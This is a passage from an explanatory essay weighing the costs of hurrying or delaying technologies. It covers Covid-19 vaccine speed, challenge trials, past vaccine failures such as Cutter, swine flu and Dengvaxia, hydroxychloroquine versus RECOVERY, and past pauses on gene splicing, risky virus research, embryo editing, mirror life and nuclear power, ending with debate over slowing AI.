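So a one-month delay would have led to between 100,000 and 1.1 million more deaths. This assumes that a month's delay would cause as many deaths as a month's gain would prevent, that every vaccine is late in every country, and that the harm is the same whichever month is lost. The last assumption is wrong, because a delay just before the Delta variant swept India in spring 2021 would have done more harm than one when few people had been offered a dose anyway.

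Even at the lowest figure, delay would have been hard to justify. About 4.4 billion people received at least one dose in the first year. If the vaccine had a hidden side effect that killed one recipient in 10,000, and nobody noticed all year, it would have killed 440,000 people. A month of extra testing that led to 100,000 more deaths from Covid-19 would then have been worthwhile only if it cut the chance of such a disaster by more than about 23 percentage points. In practice, doctors would have noticed the side effect long before 4.4 billion people were vaccinated, which further weakens the case for delay. That case would have been much stronger for a vaccine against a mild disease, or for one whose harms took years to appear.

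### The case for building factories early

Authorising a vaccine saves lives only if doses are available. The economists Juan Camilo Castillo, Amrita Ahuja and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that governments should have paid for much more manufacturing capacity, and should still do so. They estimated that capacity for another billion courses a year would bring benefits of $576 to $989 per course, while buyers were paying $6 to $40 per course.

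Companies have little financial reason to build the larger factories that faster delivery requires. A manufacturer with an order for a billion doses receives about the same revenue whether it delivers them in six months or eighteen, so the slower schedule is more profitable because it needs a smaller factory. Faster delivery matters enormously to the people waiting, but they do not pay the company for it. In a companion paper, Ahuja and colleagues concluded that governments in a hurry should fund factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for speed.

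Building factories before the trial results arrive can be worth it even for a vaccine that will probably fail. Suppose the factories cost $10 billion, the vaccine has a one-in-five chance of success, and waiting for the results before building would delay it by three months. Building early wastes $8 billion on average, since a successful vaccine would need the factories anyway. If a successful vaccine saves 100,000 lives a month, building early also saves 60,000 lives on average, for about $133,000 each. US government agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million.

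Benjamin and colleagues found a return of between $59.70 and $809 for every dollar the world actually spent. The range is wide mainly because they valued health both by what it costs health systems to gain a year of healthy life and by what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Both methods rely on Watson's count of lives saved. Dividing the benefits by eight to match Ioannidis's count would still leave a return of more than six dollars per dollar spent at the bottom of the range. However, they compared the vaccines with having no vaccine, so their results do not show how much of the return came from speed.

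Distribution was another weakness. Watson and colleagues estimated that almost 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its eligible population by the end of 2021, the target set by the World Health Organization. In low-income countries, meeting that target would have more than doubled the deaths prevented. More factories would have helped with this too, because rich countries had bought up much of the early supply.

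### Deliberately infecting volunteers

The trials themselves might have gone faster. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing phase 3 with human challenge trials, which deliberately infect consenting volunteers. An ordinary trial needs tens of thousands of participants because most of them are never exposed to the virus. If everyone is exposed, about 100 may be enough.

"Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure" suggested recruiting healthy people aged 20 to 45 who lived where the virus was spreading quickly. Researchers would first find a dose of the virus that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then give other volunteers a vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, expose them all to the virus and keep them in isolation with excellent medical care. If the vaccine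 worked, at least 3,000 more people, including the elderly, would receive it in an ordinary safety study lasting several months.

Eyal and colleagues thought challenge trials would add little risk for volunteers and might even reduce it, since many would have caught the virus anyway and received worse care. They also pointed out that society already lets people such as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors take risks for others. An October 2020 open letter supporting challenge trials had more than 100 signatories, including 15 Nobel laureates, according to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*.

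Critics worried that doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill. Researchers infect people with typhoid to test vaccines, but antibiotics can cure typhoid. It was also unclear whether anyone could give informed consent to being infected with a disease whose long-term effects were unknown. And a vaccine that protects healthy 25-year-olds may not protect 80-year-olds, who were the most likely to die. The philosopher Nicholas Evans raised a more practical objection in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* (2020). He argued that the social value used to justify a challenge trial depends on some expectation, not just the possibility, that vaccines will reach people sooner.

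The danger to volunteers was small compared with the possible benefit. Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about one in 10,000 infected people at age 25, so infecting 100 volunteers of that age would carry about a 1% chance of a death. Bringing the vaccine forward by one day would have saved thousands of lives. This argument should persuade anyone who accepts that the volunteers' consent was valid, provided the trial would have saved time.

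Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might not have saved much time. Pfizer's efficacy trial took less than four months, and the safety study that Eyal and colleagues wanted would have taken much of that time. They expected the preparations to take several weeks, but the first Covid-19 challenge study, which Britain ran with more than $45 million of government support, didn't infect its first volunteers until March 2021, three months after vaccination had begun. A country that started preparing in early 2020 might have run one much sooner. Even so, challenge trials would have helped most if the virus had been rare and ordinary trials had been slow.

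The British researchers put a small amount of virus into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29, without testing a vaccine. Killingley, Mann, Kalinova and colleagues (2022) reported in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* that 18 became infected, about 53% of those in the main analysis. The amount of virus peaked around five days after exposure. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, 15 had a reduced or distorted sense of smell, and nobody became seriously ill. The study also showed that rapid home tests were good at detecting infectious people.

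The worry about long-term effects had some basis, however. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that, in tests over about a year, infected volunteers did somewhat worse on cognitive tasks than uninfected ones, although none of them reported any problems. With so few people, this is weak evidence of lasting harm, but nobody could have warned the volunteers about it in advance with any confidence.

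### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine available within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Under this goal, announced in 2021 as the 100 Days Mission, a Covid-19 vaccine would have been available by 20 April 2020, counting from the release of the genome. The 232 days in Barnsley's study are counted from that date.

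Of the 8.33 million deaths prevented in that scenario, 4.8 million were in lower-middle-income countries and only 1.33 million were in high-income ones, which had mostly vaccinated their populations before the Delta variant arrived. Adding more factories and better health systems raised the total to 11 million. In the version where governments responded by lifting restrictions earlier, the average country also had 70 more days without them.

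CEPI paid for this research, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. More importantly, they calculated what such a vaccine would have been worth but didn't show that anyone could have made it. On 20 April 2020, Pfizer had not yet begun its first human trial. Even a company with a perfect design in January would have had to test it, manufacture it and win approval in just over three months. A 100-day vaccine is plausible mainly when the virus is closely related to one scientists have already studied, and trial sites and factories are ready. Barnsley and colleagues say the mission needs vaccine libraries and networks of trial sites, among other things.

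### Rapid vaccine capacity in 2026

The United States has been cutting some of that preparation. In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine projects. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad called the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. Kennedy said that the vaccines failed to protect effectively against respiratory infections like Covid and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader methods. Protection against catching Covid did fade quickly as the virus changed, but protection against death, which the estimates above measure, held up much better. Older vaccine methods also tend to be slower, because manufacturers may have to grow a virus or a protein before testing can begin.

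Companies can keep mRNA factories and staff busy between pandemics if they have ordinary products to sell, so the fate of Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine matters beyond flu. The FDA refused to review the vaccine early in 2026 but later relented. *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026) reported that agency scientists found shortcomings in the data. The FDA's outside advisers still backed the vaccine unanimously. *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (Lupkin, 2026) reported that on 1 August the agency was close to a decision on the vaccine, which could be the first mRNA flu shot to reach the market.

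Other preparations are also uncertain. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that US agencies want far more money to prepare for future emergencies. In May 2025, countries adopted a pandemic agreement that promises poorer countries access to vaccines, but Benjamin and colleagues note that it has no binding means of enforcement and the United States is not taking part.

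The cancelled mRNA funding was about 0.6% of what the world spent on developing and delivering Covid-19 vaccines up to the end of their first year. Bringing a vaccine forward by one day in a pandemic like Covid-19 would save more than 3,000 lives, even on the lowest estimate above. Whether the cancelled projects would have done that depends on when the next pandemic comes and whether mRNA works against it.

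## When has rushing a medicine done harm?

The Covid-19 vaccines came quickly and did far more good than harm. Three earlier vaccination campaigns went badly enough that the authorities suspended them: polio in the United States in 1955, swine flu in the United States in 1976, and dengue in the Philippines in 2016–17. Haste played a different part in each of these campaigns, which people often cite as warnings against it. For swine flu, longer trials probably would not have helped at all.

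### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. Any virus that survived could cause the disease, so the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's own and the US government's all tested the vaccine before the 1954 field trial. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that two of the first six lots tested by the government laboratory failed, and another two failed the manufacturers' tests. The organisers delayed the trial for four weeks to investigate, then carried it out successfully.

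The trial's results came out on 12 April 1955. The government licensed six manufacturers and, within days, released most of their vaccine after reading the companies' paperwork. The government's own laboratory had finished its most sensitive test for live virus on only about half the lots. The paperwork left out lots the manufacturers had thrown away, so officials could not see how often the process for killing the virus failed. One of the six, Cutter Laboratories in California, had not supplied any vaccine for the trial.

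On 25 April officials heard about a child in Chicago who had become paralysed a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Five reports from California followed the next day, and on 27 April the government asked Cutter to recall the vaccine. One clue was that paralysis tended to start in the injected limb, as it does in monkeys injected with live virus. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, linked 204 cases of polio to the vaccine, including 158 cases of paralysis and 11 deaths. Only 79 of these people had been vaccinated. Another 105 were relatives of vaccinated people, and 20 were other people in their communities.

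Speed was part of the cause. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the episode, lists several other causes, including that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process used to kill the virus. A slower launch would not have fixed that. But triple testing, as in 1954, might well have caught the worst lots, and waiting a few weeks in April would have done little harm because polio peaks in late summer.

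The government suspended the whole programme on 7 May, after more than four million injections, and began releasing vaccine again on 13 May under stricter rules. Langmuir and his colleagues found no evidence of harm from any lot released after that. In upstate New York, 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children became paralysed that season, compared with 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated. If those rates were typical, the first four million injections prevented nearly 700 cases of paralysis, over four times as many as Cutter's vaccine caused. Even this launch probably did more good than harm, though a short delay would have avoided much of the harm while keeping most of the benefit.

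### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976, more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains why the government felt it had to decide quickly. Companies grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished that year's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. After that, they could not have restarted production for several months. In March, the government's vaccine advisers recommended immunising the population. One member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead.

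The vaccine appeared safe and effective in the largest trials that any flu vaccine had ever had. The campaign then vaccinated 45 million people, about a fifth of the country, in ten weeks. Meanwhile, the virus did not spread.

The programme's monitoring system detected more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. According to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, the excess was about ten cases per million vaccinations, and 3–10% of people with the syndrome die. That implies about 450 extra cases and 14 to 45 deaths. Officials halted the campaign on 16 December.

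Researchers would almost certainly have missed this even with longer trials, because they would have expected only about one extra case among 100,000 vaccinated volunteers. The roosters were a reason to start production quickly, but the government could have waited to inject people until the virus reappeared.

Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control at the time and had recommended the campaign, was not a neutral judge of it. But he and Millar offer a serious defence, that officials feared flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, and that vaccinating in advance would save a quarter of them. Vaccinating would then save 500 lives in expectation, far more than the number of people the vaccine killed. On those numbers it was reasonable to start, but the case weakened each week the virus did not appear.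 Sencer and Millar also concede that the programme became harder to change or stop once it was a presidential initiative.

### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

Dengue has four types. A first infection is often mild, while a second, with a different type, is the most likely to be severe. Dengvaxia, a vaccine from the French company Sanofi Pasteur, seems to act like a silent first infection in people who have never had dengue. When they later catch dengue, their bodies may react as if it were a second infection.

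Sanofi obtained the first licence for its dengue vaccine in 2015, after two large trials but only one season of disease surveillance, according to *Is new dengue vaccine efficacy data a relief or cause for concern?* The researchers had taken too few blood samples at the start to tell which children had already had dengue. There was a warning that same year in the Asia-Pacific trial, where vaccinated children aged 2–5 were 7.45 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be hospitalised with severe dengue. *Vaccine-enhanced disease*, a paper on the ethics of such cases, notes that scientists already thought the most likely explanation was that the vaccine had acted like a silent first infection.

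In early 2016, the Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren aged 9–10 against dengue. At that age, 15–20% of children there had never had the disease. In November 2017, Sanofi reported that the vaccine could increase these children's risk of severe dengue, and the programme stopped. By then, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, including perhaps 125,000 to 170,000 who had never had dengue.

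It is hard to say how many people the vaccine harmed. Among children aged 9–16 with no previous dengue infection, about 1% of those given a placebo were hospitalized with dengue over five years. *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of a US advisory committee, estimates that the risk was 41% higher with the vaccine, with a confidence interval from 26% lower to 168% higher. A 41% increase would mean roughly 500 to 700 extra hospital admissions in the Philippines. That is a small part of the 5,158 dengue admissions that *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients with an increased risk* estimates among vaccinated people over four years. Most of the others were probably people whom the partly effective vaccine failed to protect.

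Speed was again only part of the cause. A longer wait would have helped, because the extra risk peaked in the third year, but it would also have left the previously infected majority unprotected. If the researchers had taken blood from every child at the start, they could have tested the suspected explanation in 2015, before the Philippine campaign began.

### Two fast decisions in 2020

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a trial. President Trump had recently said the drug showed "tremendous promise". The evidence was laboratory results, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a French study of 20 patients who had not been randomly assigned to treatment. The BMJ reported that the agency called this "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data".

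*FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* defends the decision, arguing that it gave patients a familiar drug when they had no approved alternative and helped doctors collect data. The first point is reasonable, but the second is hard to accept. By late May, the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment, and doctors had reported outcomes for 1,763 patients, according to the FDA's (2020) memorandum explaining why it was revoking the authorisation. Nearly a third of those patients had died, but without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the drug had helped them, harmed them or had no effect.

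British researchers had begun testing the same drug on 25 March, three days before the FDA authorised it. They designed their trial, RECOVERY, to be easy for busy hospitals to run. A website randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs, and staff filled in a single follow-up form. An independent committee looked at the results about every two weeks.

The RECOVERY researchers stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine on 5 June. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported that 27.0% of the 1,561 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but a large benefit was very unlikely. The FDA relied partly on this result when it revoked its authorisation of the drug on 15 June. The researchers had needed only about one patient on the drug for every 1,500 courses distributed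 from the American stockpile.

The same trial found a treatment that worked. Many guidelines had advised against giving Covid-19 patients steroids such as dexamethasone, though some hospitals used them widely. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) found that dexamethasone reduced deaths from 25.7% to 22.9% overall, and from 41.4% to 29.3% among patients on ventilators, which is about one life saved for every eight ventilated patients treated. Among patients who did not need oxygen, 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it, so it may have harmed them. A doctor relying on judgement could easily have withheld the drug from patients who needed it or given it to patients it didn't help. The researchers announced the main result in June, about three months after the trial began.

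The FDA's decision was careless because it put a drug into wide use without arranging to find out whether the drug worked, and skipping that step saved very little time.

### The cost to public trust

When a rushed product fails, people may refuse others that are safe. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* reports that the public and the media in the Philippines widely blamed the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia for dengue cases and deaths among vaccinated children. Surveys by Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. Measles killed several hundred people there in 2019. Vaccination rates had been falling before the scare, so it was not the only cause, but the loss of trust may have led to more child deaths than Dengvaxia did.

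The damage is not always so lasting. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, traces some distrust of drug companies to the Cutter incident, but says that the decline of polio made people more willing to accept vaccines in general. Americans could see that the polio vaccine worked. The swine flu campaign had no such success, and critics called it a fiasco.

### When is it worth hurrying?

The first four of the conditions below follow from the cost-of-delay test, and the fifth concerns who bears the risk.

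1. **Delay causes large, continuing losses.** This was true of Covid-19, but in 1976 the losses were only a possibility. The product also has to have a good chance of working. Thousands of people were dying each day when the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, but a drug that does not work saves none of them by arriving early.

2. **Any harm is limited and people will notice it soon.** Cutter's vaccine paralysed people within weeks and in a recognisable way. Dengvaxia's harm took years to appear and looked like ordinary dengue. With hydroxychloroquine, doctors could not have distinguished deaths caused by the drug from deaths caused by Covid-19 unless they had a comparison group.

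3. **Someone can stop, and stopping helps.** A patient can stop taking a pill, but nobody can take back an injection. When the Philippines suspended its programme, about 370,000 children had already received all three doses. A gradual rollout leaves more people to protect if something goes wrong.

4. **Developers gather the evidence while they hurry.** RECOVERY met this condition, as did the Covid-19 vaccine trials. In 1955 the government released vaccine before finishing its tests, and Sanofi's researchers failed to collect the blood samples they needed. The swine flu campaign did well here, since it had both large trials and a monitoring system that worked.

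5. **The people at risk have agreed to it.** RECOVERY's patients, or their representatives, gave written consent. The swine flu campaign had a consent form too, but it could not warn of a danger that nobody had yet found. Filipino parents could have been told about the suspected danger to never-infected children, and offered a blood test. Consent also has a limit that the Cutter case makes plain: 125 of the 204 people who got polio had never received the vaccine, so nobody had asked them.

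## What happened when societies slowed other technologies?

Scientists and governments have also deliberately held technologies back, for anywhere from seven months to several decades. Some of these delays had only minor downsides, but slowing nuclear power probably led to a great many deaths because people burned coal instead.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually grew this recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes the fear that cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes would cross between species and escape from the laboratory. An experiment that increased this fear also attracted entrepreneurs.

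In July 1974, a committee led by Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to stop the most dangerous experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee also wanted safety rules from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a conference on what should happen next, and it got both. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

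The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 scientists and 16 journalists. Most participants agreed that work should resume, with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. NIH turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The safest experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the riskiest permitted ones needed a sealed laboratory with airlocks. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The guidelines still banned a few experiments.

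No one traced any illness to recombinant DNA, so NIH relaxed the rules from 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982, which suggests that the rules did not delay medicine by much. But they did affect the race to make insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech won the race using a gene it built from chemicals, which the rules did not cover.

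Strict local rules on gene splicing did not drive the biotechnology industry out of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) says that the biotechnology company Biogen chose the city for a pilot plant because its rules provided stability.

The moratorium may have prevented no harm, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared. But nobody knew that in 1974, and seven months was a short delay to accept in return for time to think. The guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk work.

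### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers then voluntarily halted such work for about a year, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

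The US government began the next pause on 17 October 2014. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) reports that officials stopped funding new experiments to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu.

Experts disagreed widely about the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory carried a small chance of starting a pandemic, and so would kill between 2,000 and 1.4 million people on average. At the low end, stopping one laboratory for three years would save 6,000 lives on average. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu teams, replied that his laboratory's precautions made the risk many orders of magnitude smaller. If he was right, the pause delayed research and saved almost no lives.

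During the pause, a government advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and introduced a review with eight criteria, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. One criterion was that no equally effective but safer method could answer the question. Lipsitch objected that researchers could always meet this by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, but he thought the answer was not very useful because every natural strain is different. Inglesby would have preferred the new review to be working before the pause ended.

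The pause was incomplete. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that the agency kept assessing and funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The New York Times reported that the pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exceptions. NIH also decided that the pause did not cover a project it was helping to fund in Wuhan, which altered bat coronaviruses. But some researchers did find safer work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other bird flu team, told CIDRAP that his group had been studying mutations in a system without live virus.

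Worries about the Wuhan studies contributed to wider reviews in May 2024, described in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), but the reviews never took full effect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. He gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

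The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent board will review borderline projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded experiments or most purely computational work, even the design of new pathogens.

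The suspension has stopped some research that looks fairly safe. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* reported in September 2026 that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials had also stopped some antibody research. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

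The suspension ends only when agencies have issued guidance and set up the review board. One part of the policy sets a 120-day deadline for the guidance and another sets a 180-day deadline, so researchers could not tell whether to expect it in November 2026 or January 2027.

### Edited embryos

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-cutting tool, made it practical. In March 2015 one group of scientists asked colleagues to stop editing human embryos altogether, and another, which included Berg, asked them not to try heritable editing in patients. That December an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy using heritable editing until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

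In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had a safe way to stop fathers with HIV from infecting their children. A third edited child was born later. Hardly anyone defended him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

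In March 2019 Paul Berg and 17 others from seven countries called for a formal moratorium on using genetically edited embryos to start pregnancies. It would last perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never adopted it together, but most already had rules. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed them. Since late 2015, the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering applications to attempt them.

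The restraint has mostly held, and has probably done little harm so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. But pressure is growing. In May 2025 professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, and later that year a US start-up called Preventive announced $30 million in funding for research on embryo editing. It said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed the method was safe.

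### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and nobody can make one yet. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against trying in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Two of the 38 authors explained in Think Global Health that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. The bacteria could then spread through ecosystems and cause fatal infections in many species. The authors thought someone could build them within 10 to 30 years.

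Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar again, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers agreed that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that several US funders have since said they will not fund its creation. The July 2026 US policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu (虎嗅网) noted that no government had yet made the research illegal.

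Not everyone accepts the warning. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin said that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. This is somewhat reassuring for people, but antibiotics would do little to protect forests or wild animals.

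It is harder to agree on where research should stop. Mirror molecules are harmless compared with mirror cells, and they may make good drugs because they last longer in the body. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would help manufacture these molecules but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues that research should stop well short of a mirror bacterium, so that slightly overstepping the limit would not cause a disaster.

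In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) go further, saying the United States should commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. This promise is easier to make because mirror life would probably be useless as a weapon, since it would attack its makers too.

### Nuclear power

American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Safety rules were part of the reason, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when regulators demanded changes to plants already under construction. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. An MIT team estimated in 2020 that expenses such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware, caused more than half of the rise in construction costs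 between 1976 and 1987. Regulation contributed to some of those expenses too, so its exact share of the increase is hard to determine.

Coal was the main alternative to nuclear power in many countries, and it is far deadlier. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that European coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 0.07 for nuclear power. Peter Lang, an Australian researcher, calculated in 2017 that if nuclear power had kept growing as it did in its early years, it would have replaced 69,000 to 186,000 terawatt-hours of coal and gas power and prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. At the European rate for coal, that much power would have caused roughly 1.7 to 4.6 million deaths, and fewer if much of it came from gas. Lang's scenario also assumes that reactors would have become steadily cheaper, which is doubtful, but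 even a tenth of his upper estimate would be 950,000 deaths.

Germany is a clearer test because it closed working reactors. It shut eight soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the early closures led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from burning more coal. A report backed by the United Nations estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and a later study estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe. The closed reactors would have needed to cause an accident as deadly as Chernobyl every four to fifteen years to kill as many people as the extra coal. The number of additional deaths each year should fall as Germany replaces coal with wind and solar power, but it was high when the government made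 its decision.

### What made slowing easier or harder

| Technology | Who had to hold back | Could outsiders see the work? | Commercial value | Substitutes | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | A small group of specialists | Mostly, since they published and knew one another | Small then, huge later | Few | A conference within a year |
| Dangerous virus research | Laboratories with US grants | Not easily | Small | Safer experiments for some questions | A review in 2014; new guidance and a review board in 2025 |
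| Edited embryos | Any skilled team with a fertility clinic | Hardly, until a birth | Uncertain | Embryo screening | Proof of safety and broad agreement |
| Mirror life | A few laboratories | Mostly, for now | Small for bacteria, larger for molecules | Making the molecules chemically | Convincing evidence of safety |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and governments | Very easily | Large | Coal, gas and later renewables | Usually nothing |

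It helped at Asilomar that the people who wanted to do the experiments were few enough to fit in one conference centre. Visibility matters because a single hidden project can break an agreement, as He Jiankui's did. Restraint is popular when there is a substitute, but it can still do harm. Embryo screening gives most couples what they want without gene editing, but burning coal instead of using nuclear power killed many of the people it supplied with electricity.

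Slowing a technology seems to do less harm when the restrictions have a clear end condition. Berg's committee asked for a conference as well as a moratorium, so researchers knew when someone would reconsider it. The 2014 pause was also tied to a review, though that took three years. By contrast, new nuclear safety rules accumulated without anyone having to show that they prevented more deaths than the extra coal caused. An end condition can also be too demanding. "Broad agreement" on edited embryos may never come, so a pause that depends on it is close to a ban.

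### Is restraint common?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people in AI are wrong to see slowing a technology as radical. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. She also argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

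Her examples show that technology has no fixed timetable, but they give less support to the idea that restraint is wise. In one of them, the US banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. She says this bacterium kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a vaccine, but a ban of that length needs a much better justification than a seven-month moratorium does.

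The usual reply is that none of these technologies had AI's combination of commercial and military value. Gene splicing was worth little when researchers paused it, and few people wanted mirror bacteria. Countries have broken stronger agreements than these for military advantage. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme. Grace partly answers this by pointing to human genetic modification, which she says could make countries more competitive, though hardly any country pursues it. But a country that edited embryos would wait decades for the children to grow up, whereas an AI company can sell a better model within months.

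Nuclear power is a better precedent for Grace's argument, since it was valuable and many countries slowed it anyway. But those countries had other ways to generate electricity, and countries did not all slow down together. France built dozens of reactors while American utilities were cancelling theirs, and China is still building them.

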